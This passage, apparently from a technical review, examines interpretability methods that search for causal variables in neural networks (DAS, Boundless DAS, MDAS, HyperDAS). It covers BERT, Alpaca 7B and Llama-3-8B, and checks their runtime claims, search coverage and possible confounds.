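Geiger and colleagues also trained DAS on the left equality alone. In the 16-neuron network, with eight directions at layer 1, the best of three runs reached 0.90, compared with 1.00 when both equalities were trained together at the same layer and size. A subspace that works for the left equality in the two-variable test also works when the left equality is the only variable. So, assuming both tests used the same trained network, a nearly perfect subspace existed and none of the three runs found it.

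Brute force also beat DAS at layer 3, where it scored 0.57 for the left equality and DAS never scored above 0.50. A group of neurons is one kind of subspace, so DAS could in principle have found the same group. The 0.57 might be luck, because brute force tried many windows, but the layer 1 comparison is harder to dismiss. A mediocre DAS score can come from the training run rather than the site.

### Negation and word relations in BERT

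The second task was also natural language inference, with simpler sentences. The premise and hypothesis differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".

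The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word. If there is no negation, the second variable is the answer, and if there is one, the answer is the reverse. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 examples until it made no mistakes, then looked for both variables at the classification token. They report IIA for three layers and three sizes:

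| Directions per variable | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The closest neuron-aligned version scored 0.51 at every layer, so here the rotation makes even more difference than in the equality network.

At layer 7, a search for the word relation alone reached 0.88 to 0.91, but a search for both variables together reached only 0.67. This suggests that the classification token has much of the information about the words by then but not yet about negation, which may still be at other tokens. As in the calendar study, searching only one layer could have missed a good alignment.

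Testing only the largest subspace can miss a better, smaller one. At layer 11, going from 128 directions to 256 lowered IIA from 0.92 to 0.86. A larger subspace can include directions that should have kept their base values, and it can also be harder to learn.

These scores are also for training pairs, and memorization is a more serious possibility here because a rotation of 768 coordinates has 294,528 independent angles and DAS trained on only 24,000 examples. The training scores alone don't show how well the alignment works on new sentences.

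Geiger and colleagues then repeated the test for hidden word identities. Inside the subspace for the word relation at layer 9, a second rotation found one word's identity with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. The same test had given chance results in the equality network. The apparent representation of "taxi entails car" was therefore mostly a representation of "taxi" and another of "car". BERT could store the two words at layer 9 and work out their relation later.

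The first test couldn't reveal this, even with perfect IIA. A researcher has to think of the alternative explanation and train another rotation to test it.

### Checking the runtimes

Geiger and colleagues compare the time that DAS and brute force need to search one layer. For BERT, they limit the brute-force windows to five starting points among the 768 neurons (0, 64, 128, 256 and 512). They also estimate how long brute force would take to try every group of 16 of the 32 neurons in the equality network, and every group of 32 of the 768 neurons in BERT.

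| Task | Brute force as run | Brute force over every group | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 31 s for 32 groups | $6 \times 10^8$ s | 502 s |
| BERT | 198 s for 5 groups | $2 \times 10^{58}$ s | 1,105 s |

The estimates are easy to check. In the equality network, 31 seconds for 32 groups is 0.97 seconds per group, and

$$\binom{32}{16} = 601{,}080{,}390.$$

Multiplying these gives $5.8 \times 10^8$ seconds, or about 18 years. In BERT, 198 seconds for five groups is 39.6 seconds per group, and

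$$\binom{768}{32} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{56},$$

which gives $1.7 \times 10^{58}$ seconds. Both results match the paper's rounded numbers.

The estimate for BERT is low. The smallest size in the accuracy experiments was 64 directions, and there are about $2 \times 10^{94}$ ways to choose 64 neurons out of 768. The estimate also counts the ways to place only one variable. This makes no difference in the equality network, because choosing 16 of the 32 neurons for one variable leaves exactly 16 for the other. In BERT, choosing 32 neurons for each variable gives about $4 \times 10^{112}$ combinations.

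DAS took 16 times as long as the brute-force search that Geiger and colleagues actually ran in the equality network, and almost six times as long as the one in BERT. In the time of one DAS run, brute force could have scored about 518 groups in the equality network and 28 in BERT. The enormous savings from DAS are relative to a complete brute-force search, which is infeasible.

The comparison also overstates DAS's advantage, because trying every group of neurons is certain to find the best group, while DAS uses gradient descent and may stop at a poor subspace, as it did for the left equality. But DAS can use any directions in the layer, and in both networks the best subspaces didn't line up with single neurons. Even the 18-year search would therefore have missed the alignment that DAS found in about eight minutes.

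### The part of the search that remained

The times of 502 and 1,105 seconds each cover one layer and one subspace size. Geiger and colleagues tried three layers and three sizes in the 32-neuron equality network, and running each of the nine combinations once would take about 75 minutes. If the two variables have equal sizes, each can have 1 to 16 directions, so the three layers give 48 combinations, which would take 6.7 hours. If the sizes can differ, there are 1,488 combinations, which would take 8.6 days. Chang and colleagues used the same task for the 96-rotation sweep they ran in 2026.

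Many more candidates remain untested in BERT. With 12 layers and up to 384 directions for each of two equal-sized variables, there are 4,608 candidates at the classification token alone. Testing them all at 1,105 seconds each would take 59 days. The published results cover nine of them. If the two variables can differ in size, there are 3.5 million candidates, and testing them would take about 124 years. The perfect score at layer 9 shows that a coarse list of sizes is enough in practice to find a good alignment, but testing only those sizes can't establish the smallest subspace that would work.

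Testing competing algorithms adds computing time because each high-level model needs its own rotations, as do the checks for hidden identities. The accuracy results for the two tasks include 90 trained alignments, each the best of three runs. If every run took as long as the published times, all 270 would take about 53 hours on a single GPU.

#### Both variables in the same layer

The single rotation that Geiger and colleagues train for both variables makes the search joint in the variables, but not across layers.

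Three layers allow nine ways to place two variables, and this method covers the three in which they share a layer. The restriction is reasonable for the equality task, since neither relation depends on the other and the network can compute both at once. In BERT, it excludes 132 of the 144 possible placements. The scores at layer 7 suggest that information about the words reaches the classification token before information about negation does, so the earliest sites for the two variables may well be in different layers. The restriction would rule out every workable placement for an algorithm that computes one variable from another.

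#### Only the classification token

Geiger and colleagues limited the rotation to BERT's classification token because they estimated that a rotation over all tokens would have about 15.4 billion parameters. That figure corresponds to an input of about 162 tokens. A full rotation would have 155 billion parameters at BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, and about 312 million for the roughly 23 tokens of the taxi example. Even the smaller rotation would have nearly three times as many parameters as BERT itself.

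Checking one token at a time would avoid this, because each run would use the same 768 × 768 rotation as the classification token. Covering 23 tokens, 12 layers and three sizes would take 828 runs, or about 11 days.

The sentences in this task also vary in length, so the seventh token might be a noun in one example and a preposition in the next. A researcher would have to define sites by the role of the word, such as "the word that differs between the sentences", and then find that word in every base and source. The 2021 study avoided this problem by padding every sentence to the same template. The classification token doesn't have this problem because it's always first.

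The classification token was also a good place to look because BERT's answer comes directly from it, so anything that affects the answer has to be there in the last layer. That makes success at some late layer more likely, but success there doesn't show where the network first computes a variable or which tokens the variable passes through on the way.

Both studies also had the advantage of using networks trained for the task. *Scaling interpretability with LLMs*, which later applied DAS to a seven-billion-parameter language model, describes this as a weakness of earlier work. Researchers often found alignments in a model fine-tuned for one task, sometimes with inputs of a fixed length and template, and it was unclear whether those alignments would hold for other inputs.

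## Learning the size of the subspace in Alpaca 7B

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) searched for alignments in Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA with extra training to follow instructions. They did not fine-tune Alpaca on their task, and they knew of no earlier work that had applied causal abstraction to a general-purpose language model with billions of parameters. They also changed DAS so that gradient descent learns the subspace size together with the rotation, though the researcher still has to choose the site.

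### The price-tagging task

The prompt tells Alpaca to say "Yes" if an item costs between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and "No" otherwise, then gives a price. In this example, the right answer is "Yes" for 3.50 dollars and "No" for 9.50. The amounts are random numbers from 0.00 to 9.99. Wu and colleagues kept the gap between the two bounds within 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. Within it, Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly.

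The task is this simple because open models were so limited in 2023. Wu and colleagues tried math, logic, coding and question-answering problems on several models, but mostly failed to find a multi-step reasoning task that models of 7 to 30 billion parameters could solve.

They proposed four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary* has one true/false variable for whether the price is above the lower bound. The output step checks the upper bound.
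- *Left and right boundary* has a true/false variable for each bound and answers yes if both are true.
- *Mid-point distance* computes the point halfway between the bounds and answers yes if the price is within half the bracket's width of it. Only the mid-point is aligned with the network.
- *Bracket identity* stores the two bounds as a single value and compares the price with them in the output step.

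One of their training examples shows how a swap tests the first model. The base has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, so the answer is no. The source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50, so its answer is also no, but its price is above its lower bound. Copying the result of that lower-bound check into the base makes the algorithm treat 1.50 as high enough, and since 1.50 is also below 7.50, the predicted answer becomes yes. If the source's final answer were copied instead, the prediction would still be no.

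### Replacing the size with a movable boundary

Wu and colleagues' method, Boundless DAS, starts with a full rotation $Q$, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for Alpaca, and assigns each variable an unbroken block of the rotated coordinates. Using unbroken blocks doesn't limit the choice of subspace, because the rotation can put any direction in any position. The size of a variable's subspace is the distance between the two ends of its block.

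Since gradient descent can't adjust a whole-number size, Boundless DAS uses a soft mask, which gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. For a block from $b_1$ to $b_2$, the weight of coordinate $i$ is

$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a number called the temperature. The swap for one variable becomes

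$$h = Q^\top\big[(1-M)\circ Qh_b + M\circ Qh_s\big],$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate with a weight of 0.55 gets 55% of its source value plus 45% of its base value.

During training, the temperature falls from 50 to 0.1. For a block from 0 to 300, the formula gives these weights:

| Temperature | Coordinate 150 | Coordinate 290 | Coordinate 310 | Coordinate 450 |
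|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the start, moving the boundary slightly changes the weights of hundreds of coordinates, so the training error shows whether a wider or narrower block would work better. As the temperature drops, moving the boundary changes only the weights of coordinates near it, so the boundary tends to move less and less. For scoring, the program rounds every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the soft swap back into an ordinary DAS swap.

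When a high-level model has two variables, each gets its own block in the same rotation, as in the earlier DAS experiments. Wu and colleagues required the two blocks to have the same width. They also swapped in values from only one source at a time.

#### How wide the learned subspaces were

Wu and colleagues examined the boundaries in a sample of 100 runs. In some runs the block shrank to nothing, which they count as failing to find the variable. In the successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the representation, or about 205 to 410 directions. IIA stayed stable while the blocks shrank, so many of the original directions were unnecessary.

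That is still a large subspace for a true/false variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gave each true/false variable in a logic task a single direction in GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters, and found nearly perfect alignments at some sites. Alpaca may spread its comparisons over more directions, but the learned subspace could also be larger than necessary. The objective in *Interpretability at Scale* is the same cross-entropy that DAS uses, with no term that rewards a smaller subspace. Training ordinary DAS at a few fixed sizes on the same sites would help determine whether the extra directions are needed.

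### What the scores say about Alpaca

The table gives the highest IIA for each high-level model across all the sites, along with the approximate score from a random rotation:

| High-level model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The random baselines differ because some swaps leave the predicted answer unchanged more often than others. Each boundary model gains 36 to 40 points over its own baseline, while the other two gain only 10 to 12. Scores can exceed Alpaca's 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes replaces a faulty intermediate value with a good one.

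The boundary variables align well around layer 10 at a token shortly after the price, poorly at the next four tokens, and well again in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the comparisons near the price and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

#### Controls

With 16.8 million parameters in the rotation, Boundless DAS might create a link between activations and answers that Alpaca doesn't normally use. To test how far this could raise IIA, Wu and colleagues ran it on the first layer of a LLaMA network with random weights. The best IIA was 69%, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common label. The subspaces could make the network more likely to output "yes" or "no", but couldn't make it choose the correct one. Other subspaces could push it toward "dog" and "give". IIA fell to zero when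 Wu and colleagues changed the prompts or used a second random network.

In Alpaca, the alignments held up under similar changes to the prompts. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the left boundary on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second. With both boundaries, it was 0.83 when they put unrelated sentences such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" before the instruction, and also when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

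In the last test, IIA dropped in the top layers at the last token, probably because those activations already contain the particular word that Alpaca is about to produce. So a high score there on the original prompts doesn't show that the subspace holds only the comparisons.

Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 questions that Alpaca gets wrong. IIA for the two-boundary model still reached 0.71, so Alpaca may make the same comparisons on these questions and fail at a later step.

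### Which sites Wu and colleagues searched

They trained Boundless DAS at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, numbered 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. At each layer, they trained it separately at each token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they included the token just before the first digit, where they expected to find nothing. They did not use gradient descent to choose any of these sites.

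Each run used 20,000 examples for three epochs and took about 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU. Wu and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds and reported the best result. The experiments together took about two weeks on 16 GPUs, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours, enough for about 3,600 runs.

The search covers roughly the last dozen of the prompt's 80 or so tokens, in seven layers. That makes 84 sites, or 3% of the 2,560 sites across the whole prompt and all 32 layers. With three seeds, testing one high-level model takes 252 runs, or about a day on 16 GPUs. Searching the same positions in all 32 layers would take four and a half days, and searching the whole prompt in every layer would take a month.

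For the two boundary models, it makes sense to start the search at the price, because Alpaca can't compute whether the price is above the lower bound at earlier positions. Within the chosen positions, the main risk is missing a variable that is present only in layers between the sampled ones. The good alignments show that the coarse grid was enough to find the comparisons, though not the exact layer where they first appear.

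The mid-point and the bracket, however, don't depend on the price. Alpaca could compute them while processing the instruction and store them at those earlier tokens, where later tokens can access them through attention. A swap at the price or after it wouldn't change the stored values. Even the control token could hold a mid-point or a bracket, because both bounds come before it. The low scores are therefore evidence against these variables only at the sites searched, and the comparison between the four algorithms is less even than it appears in the table.

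The search also looked at one token at a time, so it could not find a variable spread across several tokens. Wu and colleagues say that a joint rotation over just ten tokens would not fit in an A100's memory.

### What the O(m) claim counts

Wu and colleagues say that DAS takes $O(n \times m)$ time and Boundless DAS takes $O(m)$, where $n$ is the width of the representation and $m$ is the number of variables. This notation describes how the work grows, ignoring constant factors. They argue that DAS should in principle run once for every subspace size from 1 to $n$, while Boundless DAS learns the size in a single run.

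The claim counts training runs at one site. Searching over layers and positions multiplies both counts by $L \cdot T$, so a separate search takes $m \cdot L \cdot T \cdot n$ trainings with DAS and $m \cdot L \cdot T$ with Boundless DAS. The table works this out for two variables in Alpaca, with 32 layers, 80 positions and 1.5 hours for every training:

| How the size is chosen | Trainings at one site | Trainings at all sites | Time on one GPU |
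|---|---|---|---|
| Every size from 1 to 4,096 | 8,192 | 21 million | 3,600 years |
| A list of four sizes | 8 | 20,480 | 3.5 years |
| Learned boundary | 2 | 5,120 | 320 days |

Nobody runs the search in the first row. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would try only some of the sizes, and they warn that this could miss real structure. Compared with trying four sizes, learning the boundary reduces the search by a factor of four rather than 4,096.

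When one rotation holds both variables, Boundless DAS saves more runs than the claim suggests, because a single run covers both. DAS would need 2,048 runs if the two subspaces had to be the same size, or about 8.4 million if their sizes could differ, which is far more than $n \times m$.

The notation also leaves out what happens inside a training run. A learned boundary can end up anywhere, so Boundless DAS has to keep the full rotation matrix. Wu and colleagues note that keeping such a matrix orthogonal during training means storing several copies of it. A low-rank rotation with 512 directions has one-eighth as many parameters. The 1.5 hours in the table come from Boundless DAS, so they may overstate the time for the first two rows.

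### How researchers have chosen the size since

Several later studies still set the size by hand. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, treats the size as an adjustable setting and uses low-rank rotations to save computation.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, train a separate rotation for each subspace size. Their small networks read a series of tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. They use DAS to look for a running count. In recurrent networks with states 128 numbers wide, they try 16 and 64 directions and keep the better result. They explain that they try only these two sizes because the number of directions had little effect on the score in an initial search.

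Other results from Grant and colleagues show that this doesn't hold for every size. In some experiments, they replace the rotation with a more flexible linear map. With this map, on one version of the task, a single direction gives an IIA of 0.68 for the count in one type of recurrent network, while the better of the two larger sizes gives 0.99. On another version, the scores are 0.94 and 0.99. A short list of sizes can therefore work well over a broad range but still fail if all its sizes are too small.

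A fixed size is also convenient for comparing algorithms. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, ask how language models decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. One high-level model has a variable for the difference between the numbers and another for the difference between the units. One alternative converts both quantities to a common scale. Sasaki and colleagues give every high-level model 1,024 directions in total, divided evenly among its variables, so that no algorithm scores higher just because it has more directions to swap. They repeat the test with 256, 512 and 2,048 directions in Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, and the number-and-unit model scores highest each time. That consistent ranking is enough for their question, even if none of these sizes is the smallest that would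 work.

Some researchers choose the size based on the variable's possible values. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses one direction in its logic task because the variables are true or false. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) also learns one direction for whether a sentence contains a filler, a word such as "what" that stands in for a phrase missing later in the sentence. This avoids searching over sizes, but a variable with two values doesn't necessarily occupy one direction. In the 16-neuron equality network, using eight directions instead of one for each true/false variable raised IIA from 0.88 to 1.00.

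*Bucketing the Good Apples* also describes Boundless DAS as more scalable than DAS. Yet the paper uses a fixed list of subspace sizes (32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions) for a search in Llama-3.1-8B, where the variable is the language spoken in a given city. Li Puyin and colleagues first tried these sizes at widely spaced layers, then looked more closely where the scores were promising and settled on layer 14. Testing only some sizes and layers reduces the number of training runs, but it can miss a narrow range of layers where the variable would have aligned well.

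These studies give reasons to keep the size search short, but they don't show that a learned boundary gives worse alignments. Learning the boundary saves less work when there are only a few sizes to try, and it requires the full rotation matrix and a temperature schedule. A researcher could shrink the matrix by setting a maximum size in advance, but would then be choosing a limit by hand again.

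## Choosing token positions with a second network in Llama 3 8B

Boundless DAS learns the size of a subspace, but a researcher still has to choose its token position. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize DAS for assuming that researchers can run a brute-force search over sites. They instead use a second neural network, which takes both prompts as input and selects the tokens separately for each base-source pair. They tested it on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

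Checking positions one by one works when all the sentences have the same structure. For instance, *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) intervenes at every layer and every position from the filler word onward. In free text, as in the sentences of varying length used with BERT, the positions don't line up. For example, the city comes first in "Vienna is in" and last in "I love Paris".

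Researchers therefore usually choose the last token of a city's name, such as "nna" in "Vienna", and assume that the model has gathered its information about the city there. Sun and colleagues point out that earlier work found exceptions.

### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

Sun and colleagues evaluated their method on *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can separate the facts a model stores about one entity. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity type has its own attributes, 23 across all five. The attributes for cities are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

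Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Replacing the values in the base's continent subspace with the source's should change the answer from Europe to Asia. If the base is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as French. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as predicted, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

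The benchmark mostly uses prompts that the model already answers correctly, so an intervention that does nothing gets an Iso score near 100 and a Cause score near 0, for an average of about 50. Copying the whole vector at the entity's last token scored only about 40 in Llama-2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, because it also changes the other attributes.

Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer, so nothing stops it from including directions that also carry other attributes. Huang and colleagues' alternative, multi-task DAS (MDAS), adds a second term to the training objective. For a target attribute $A$ and a set $O$ of other attributes, it minimizes

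$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{A^* \in O}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*).$$

Both terms are cross-entropies. The first is low when the model gives the source's value for $A$, and the second is low when it keeps the base's value for the other attributes. On the country attribute, for cities outside the training data, DAS scored 84 on Cause and 30 on Iso, while MDAS scored 66 on Cause and 83 on Iso.

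MDAS searches only the last token of the entity's name. Huang and colleagues call this a simplification to establish baseline results, and expect the best methods to consider other tokens. Even with one token position, the 23 attributes, 32 layers and four subspace sizes they tried make a grid of 2,944 candidates. Trying 20 positions would increase that to 58,880. Training took about 50 seconds per 1,000 examples on one GPU.

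Using a fixed token is still common. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, built a similar benchmark to test whether an intervention can change how a model categorizes an entity. Most of their methods use one preset layer and a subject token that the prompt template determines, although some variants swap subspaces in several neighboring layers at once.

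### How HyperDAS picks tokens and directions

HyperDAS is a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another computation, here an interchange intervention. Its inputs are the base text, the source text and a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city".

The description passes through a transformer with eight blocks. Each block has self-attention over the description's tokens and two more attention steps, one over Llama's activations on the base prompt and one over its activations on the source prompt. These two steps can read every layer of Llama. The transformer outputs a single vector $e$, which represents the requested variable and also depends on the two prompts.

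HyperDAS then scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. It combines the two tokens' activations at one preset layer and compares the result with $e$. Each base token also has the option of keeping its own value. The scores for a base token become weights that add up to 1. Writing $x_i$ for the activations at base token $i$ and $y_j$ for those at source token $j$, the replacement is

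$$\tilde{x}_i = g_{i0}\,x_i + \sum_j g_{ij}\,y_j,$$

where $g_{i0}$ is the weight on keeping the base value. If "nna" has a weight of 0.9 on "Paris" and 0.1 on itself, its replacement is 90% "Paris" and 10% "nna". Gradient descent can adjust these weights, as it does the soft mask in Boundless DAS.

The subspace comes from a matrix $R_0$ of 128 directions, which training adjusts but which is the same for every prompt. A small network converts $e$ into a vector $v$, and HyperDAS reflects the directions with a Householder transformation:

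$$R = \left(I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right)R_0.$$

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions are still at right angles and HyperDAS doesn't have to correct them for each prompt. The swap then gives each base token the activations

$$x_i + RR^\top(\tilde{x}_i - x_i).$$

Training adjusts only the second network and $R_0$, using examples that should change the answer and examples that should not.

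For testing, HyperDAS replaces the soft weights with yes-or-no choices. It keeps a pairing only if its weight is the highest for both the base token and the source token, and it leaves all other tokens unchanged. To prepare for this, Sun and colleagues add a penalty when the weights on one source token sum to more than 1. The penalty applies if two base tokens put weights of 0.9 and 0.8 on "Paris", but not if the weights are 0.9 and 0.05. They introduce it halfway through training, so the network can find a workable solution before it has to make sharp choices. HyperDAS can keep several pairings, and it picks more than one token 53% of the time. It can therefore select some of the million or so sets of positions in a 20-token prompt without training on each set.

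#### How different the subspaces can be

The formula for $R$ allows the subspaces for different attributes to differ only slightly. A reflection leaves every direction orthogonal to $v$ unchanged, so the reflected subspace shares at least 127 of its 128 dimensions with the original. The subspaces for any two attributes therefore share at least 126 dimensions. At a given pair of tokens, any difference between swapping the country and swapping the language must come from at most two directions in each subspace.

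Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ form a separate cluster for each attribute, with latitude and longitude close together, and suggest that this is how HyperDAS keeps attributes apart. Two directions may be enough to keep attributes apart, but taking the country from one source and the language from another would cause the conflict described earlier for overlapping subspaces. RAVEL can't detect that conflict because it swaps one attribute at a time.

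### Scores against the fixed token

The table gives Disentangle scores for MDAS at the last entity token and for three versions of HyperDAS. For the symmetric version, Sun and colleagues randomly reverse the order of the base and source tokens when scoring a pairing, so that HyperDAS has to treat them alike.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, one network per type | HyperDAS, one network for all types | Symmetric HyperDAS, one network per type |
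|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 66.9 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 74.8 | 75.3 | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 69.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Physical objects | 91.5 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Verbs | 77.0 | 96.0 | 91.4 | 62.6 |
| Average | 75.9 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 76.9 |

These averages come from the separate Cause and Iso scores. The paper reports 80.7 for the single network, a point lower than the average of the two scores in that row.

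With one network per type, HyperDAS beats MDAS by almost nine points on average, but most of the gain comes from cities and verbs. The two methods are about equal for Nobel laureates. For occupations, HyperDAS disturbs the other attributes less often, which raises the Iso score from 88 to 99. The Cause score stays at about 50, meaning that about half of the swaps that should change the answer still fail.

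#### The layer and the size

Sun and colleagues chose the intervention layer themselves before training. The second network can read all of Llama's layers but can intervene only in the chosen one. For cities, they trained it separately at 16 layers, every second one, and both HyperDAS and MDAS did best around layer 15. In the caption of the main results, they say each score is from the best layer between 10 and 15, but in the text they describe the scores as results for layer 15.

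That range suits cities but may not suit the other types. In Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types. If Llama-3-8B is similar, a wider search could raise some of the scores in the table, including those for MDAS.

The layer also affects which tokens HyperDAS selects. In the source prompt, it nearly always takes the attribute from the entity's name. In the base prompt, it favors the entity's name at layer 15, but at layer 7 it often picks seemingly random tokens or the marker at the start of the text. At layer 29, it often picks punctuation in prompts written as structured data. The learned token positions are therefore hard to interpret without also searching over layers.

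They also chose the subspace size by hand, trying sizes from 32 to 2,048 directions and settling on 128.

### When the second network pays for itself

Sun and colleagues measured the computation used in one pass through the training data for the country attribute. At one layer, HyperDAS used 468,923 trillion arithmetic operations, 2.4 times as many as the 193,833 trillion that MDAS used.

With the same examples and the same number of passes, HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS whether it covers one attribute or 23, because both methods need training examples for each attribute. Sharing one network across attributes would save computation only if it let HyperDAS learn each attribute from less than about 41% of the examples MDAS needs, or if HyperDAS worked on descriptions outside its training data. Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on new prompts, but only for attributes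 it had trained on.

HyperDAS uses less computation because it searches all the token positions in one training run, while MDAS has to train a new rotation for each position it tries. The next table gives the computation for one attribute in units of one MDAS training run. The first row uses measured values, and the other rows multiply them by the number of training runs. A token role is a description such as "last token of the name" or "word after the name".

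| Search | MDAS | HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 token role | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1 layer, 3 token roles | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1 layer, 20 token roles | 20 | 2.4 |
| 16 layers, 20 token roles | 320 | 39 |
| 16 layers, 20 roles in the base and 20 in the source | 6,400 | 39 |

MDAS and HyperDAS need the same amount of compute when there are three token roles to search. If a researcher has good reason to look only at the last token of the name, MDAS needs less. If the base and source tokens can have different roles, two options for each make four combinations, and HyperDAS needs less. This comparison assumes that HyperDAS finds a pairing as good as the best one in the full search, but Sun and colleagues didn't run that search to check.

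The break-even point for memory is different. Llama takes 16 GB. HyperDAS adds 52 GB regardless of the number of attributes, while MDAS adds 4.1 GB per attribute, so MDAS needs more memory for 13 or more attributes. For all 23, MDAS needs 110 GB in total and HyperDAS needs 68 GB.

However, this applies only if all the MDAS rotations train at once. A researcher could instead train them one after another in about 20 GB, saving each when it's done. Even with 2,048 directions, a finished rotation has 8.4 million parameters and takes up about 34 MB. HyperDAS needs 68 GB even for a single attribute, so MDAS may be the only option for a laboratory with small GPUs.

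Once trained, HyperDAS can also choose tokens in a new prompt without anyone marking where the entity is. But it needs its own tuning. Sun and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each dataset and had to balance the penalty on the token weights.

### Finding a variable or adding information

DAS uses the same rotation for every prompt, while HyperDAS reads both prompts and then chooses the tokens and adjusts the subspace for that pair. HyperDAS might therefore learn interventions that produce the right answer even if Llama doesn't store the variable where it intervenes. Sun and colleagues raise this objection and made several design choices in response to it.

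One shortcut appeared in the experiments. Suppose the description asks for the latitude of a city and the base asks which country Vienna is in. The answer should stay Austria. If HyperDAS can detect that the base asks about the country, it can make no swap whenever the question and the description differ, and it would get a perfect Iso score without separating latitude from country.

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hide part of the base prompt from the second network, from the word that names the attribute onward. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at earlier tokens can't contain information about that word. An earlier example in the prompt could still reveal the attribute, and some RAVEL prompts state one city's country before asking for another's. The mask also narrows the search. HyperDAS can't select hidden tokens, so it never tests the end of the base prompt,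 where Llama forms the answer.

Requiring discrete choices at test time also exposes versions of HyperDAS that succeed only with soft weights. Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS on occupations with no penalty on the token weights, with a moderate penalty and with too strong a penalty. All three versions scored about 94 with soft weights. But the version without a penalty copied one source token into most of the base, and the version with too strong a penalty blended all the source activations together. Both did badly when they had to choose one-to-one pairings.

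The symmetric version addresses a more basic concern, that the ordinary version can read and write a variable at different tokens. If a model stores a variable at some token, reading it from the source and writing it into the base should both use that token. For cities with three-token names, the ordinary version reads from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but mostly writes to the second-to-last token in the base. The second-to-last token may be an effective place to insert a country rather than where Llama stores it.

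Requiring symmetry cuts the average advantage over MDAS from almost nine points to one. Most of the loss comes from verbs. For cities and physical objects, the symmetric version does slightly better than the ordinary one, so the gains there don't depend on reading and writing at different tokens. A single symmetric network for all entity types averages 54.8, little better than making no swap.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of HyperDAS and tested the rest on cities. Without the attention steps that let the description encoder read Llama's activations, the score fell from 82.4 to 76.1. In that version, $v$ depends only on the description, so HyperDAS can't adapt the subspace to each pair of prompts. It still beats MDAS by nine points, which suggests that more than half of the improvement doesn't come from adapting the subspace. When they removed the subspace and let HyperDAS swap only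 whole vectors, Cause fell to 0.8 and Iso was 97.4, so that version seems to have learned to leave the base unchanged.

The prompts in these tests are new, but all 3,552 of RAVEL's cities are in the training data. A network that adapts its intervention to each pair could in principle learn which answer goes with which city. RAVEL has a separate split for unseen entities, and scores on it would help rule this out.

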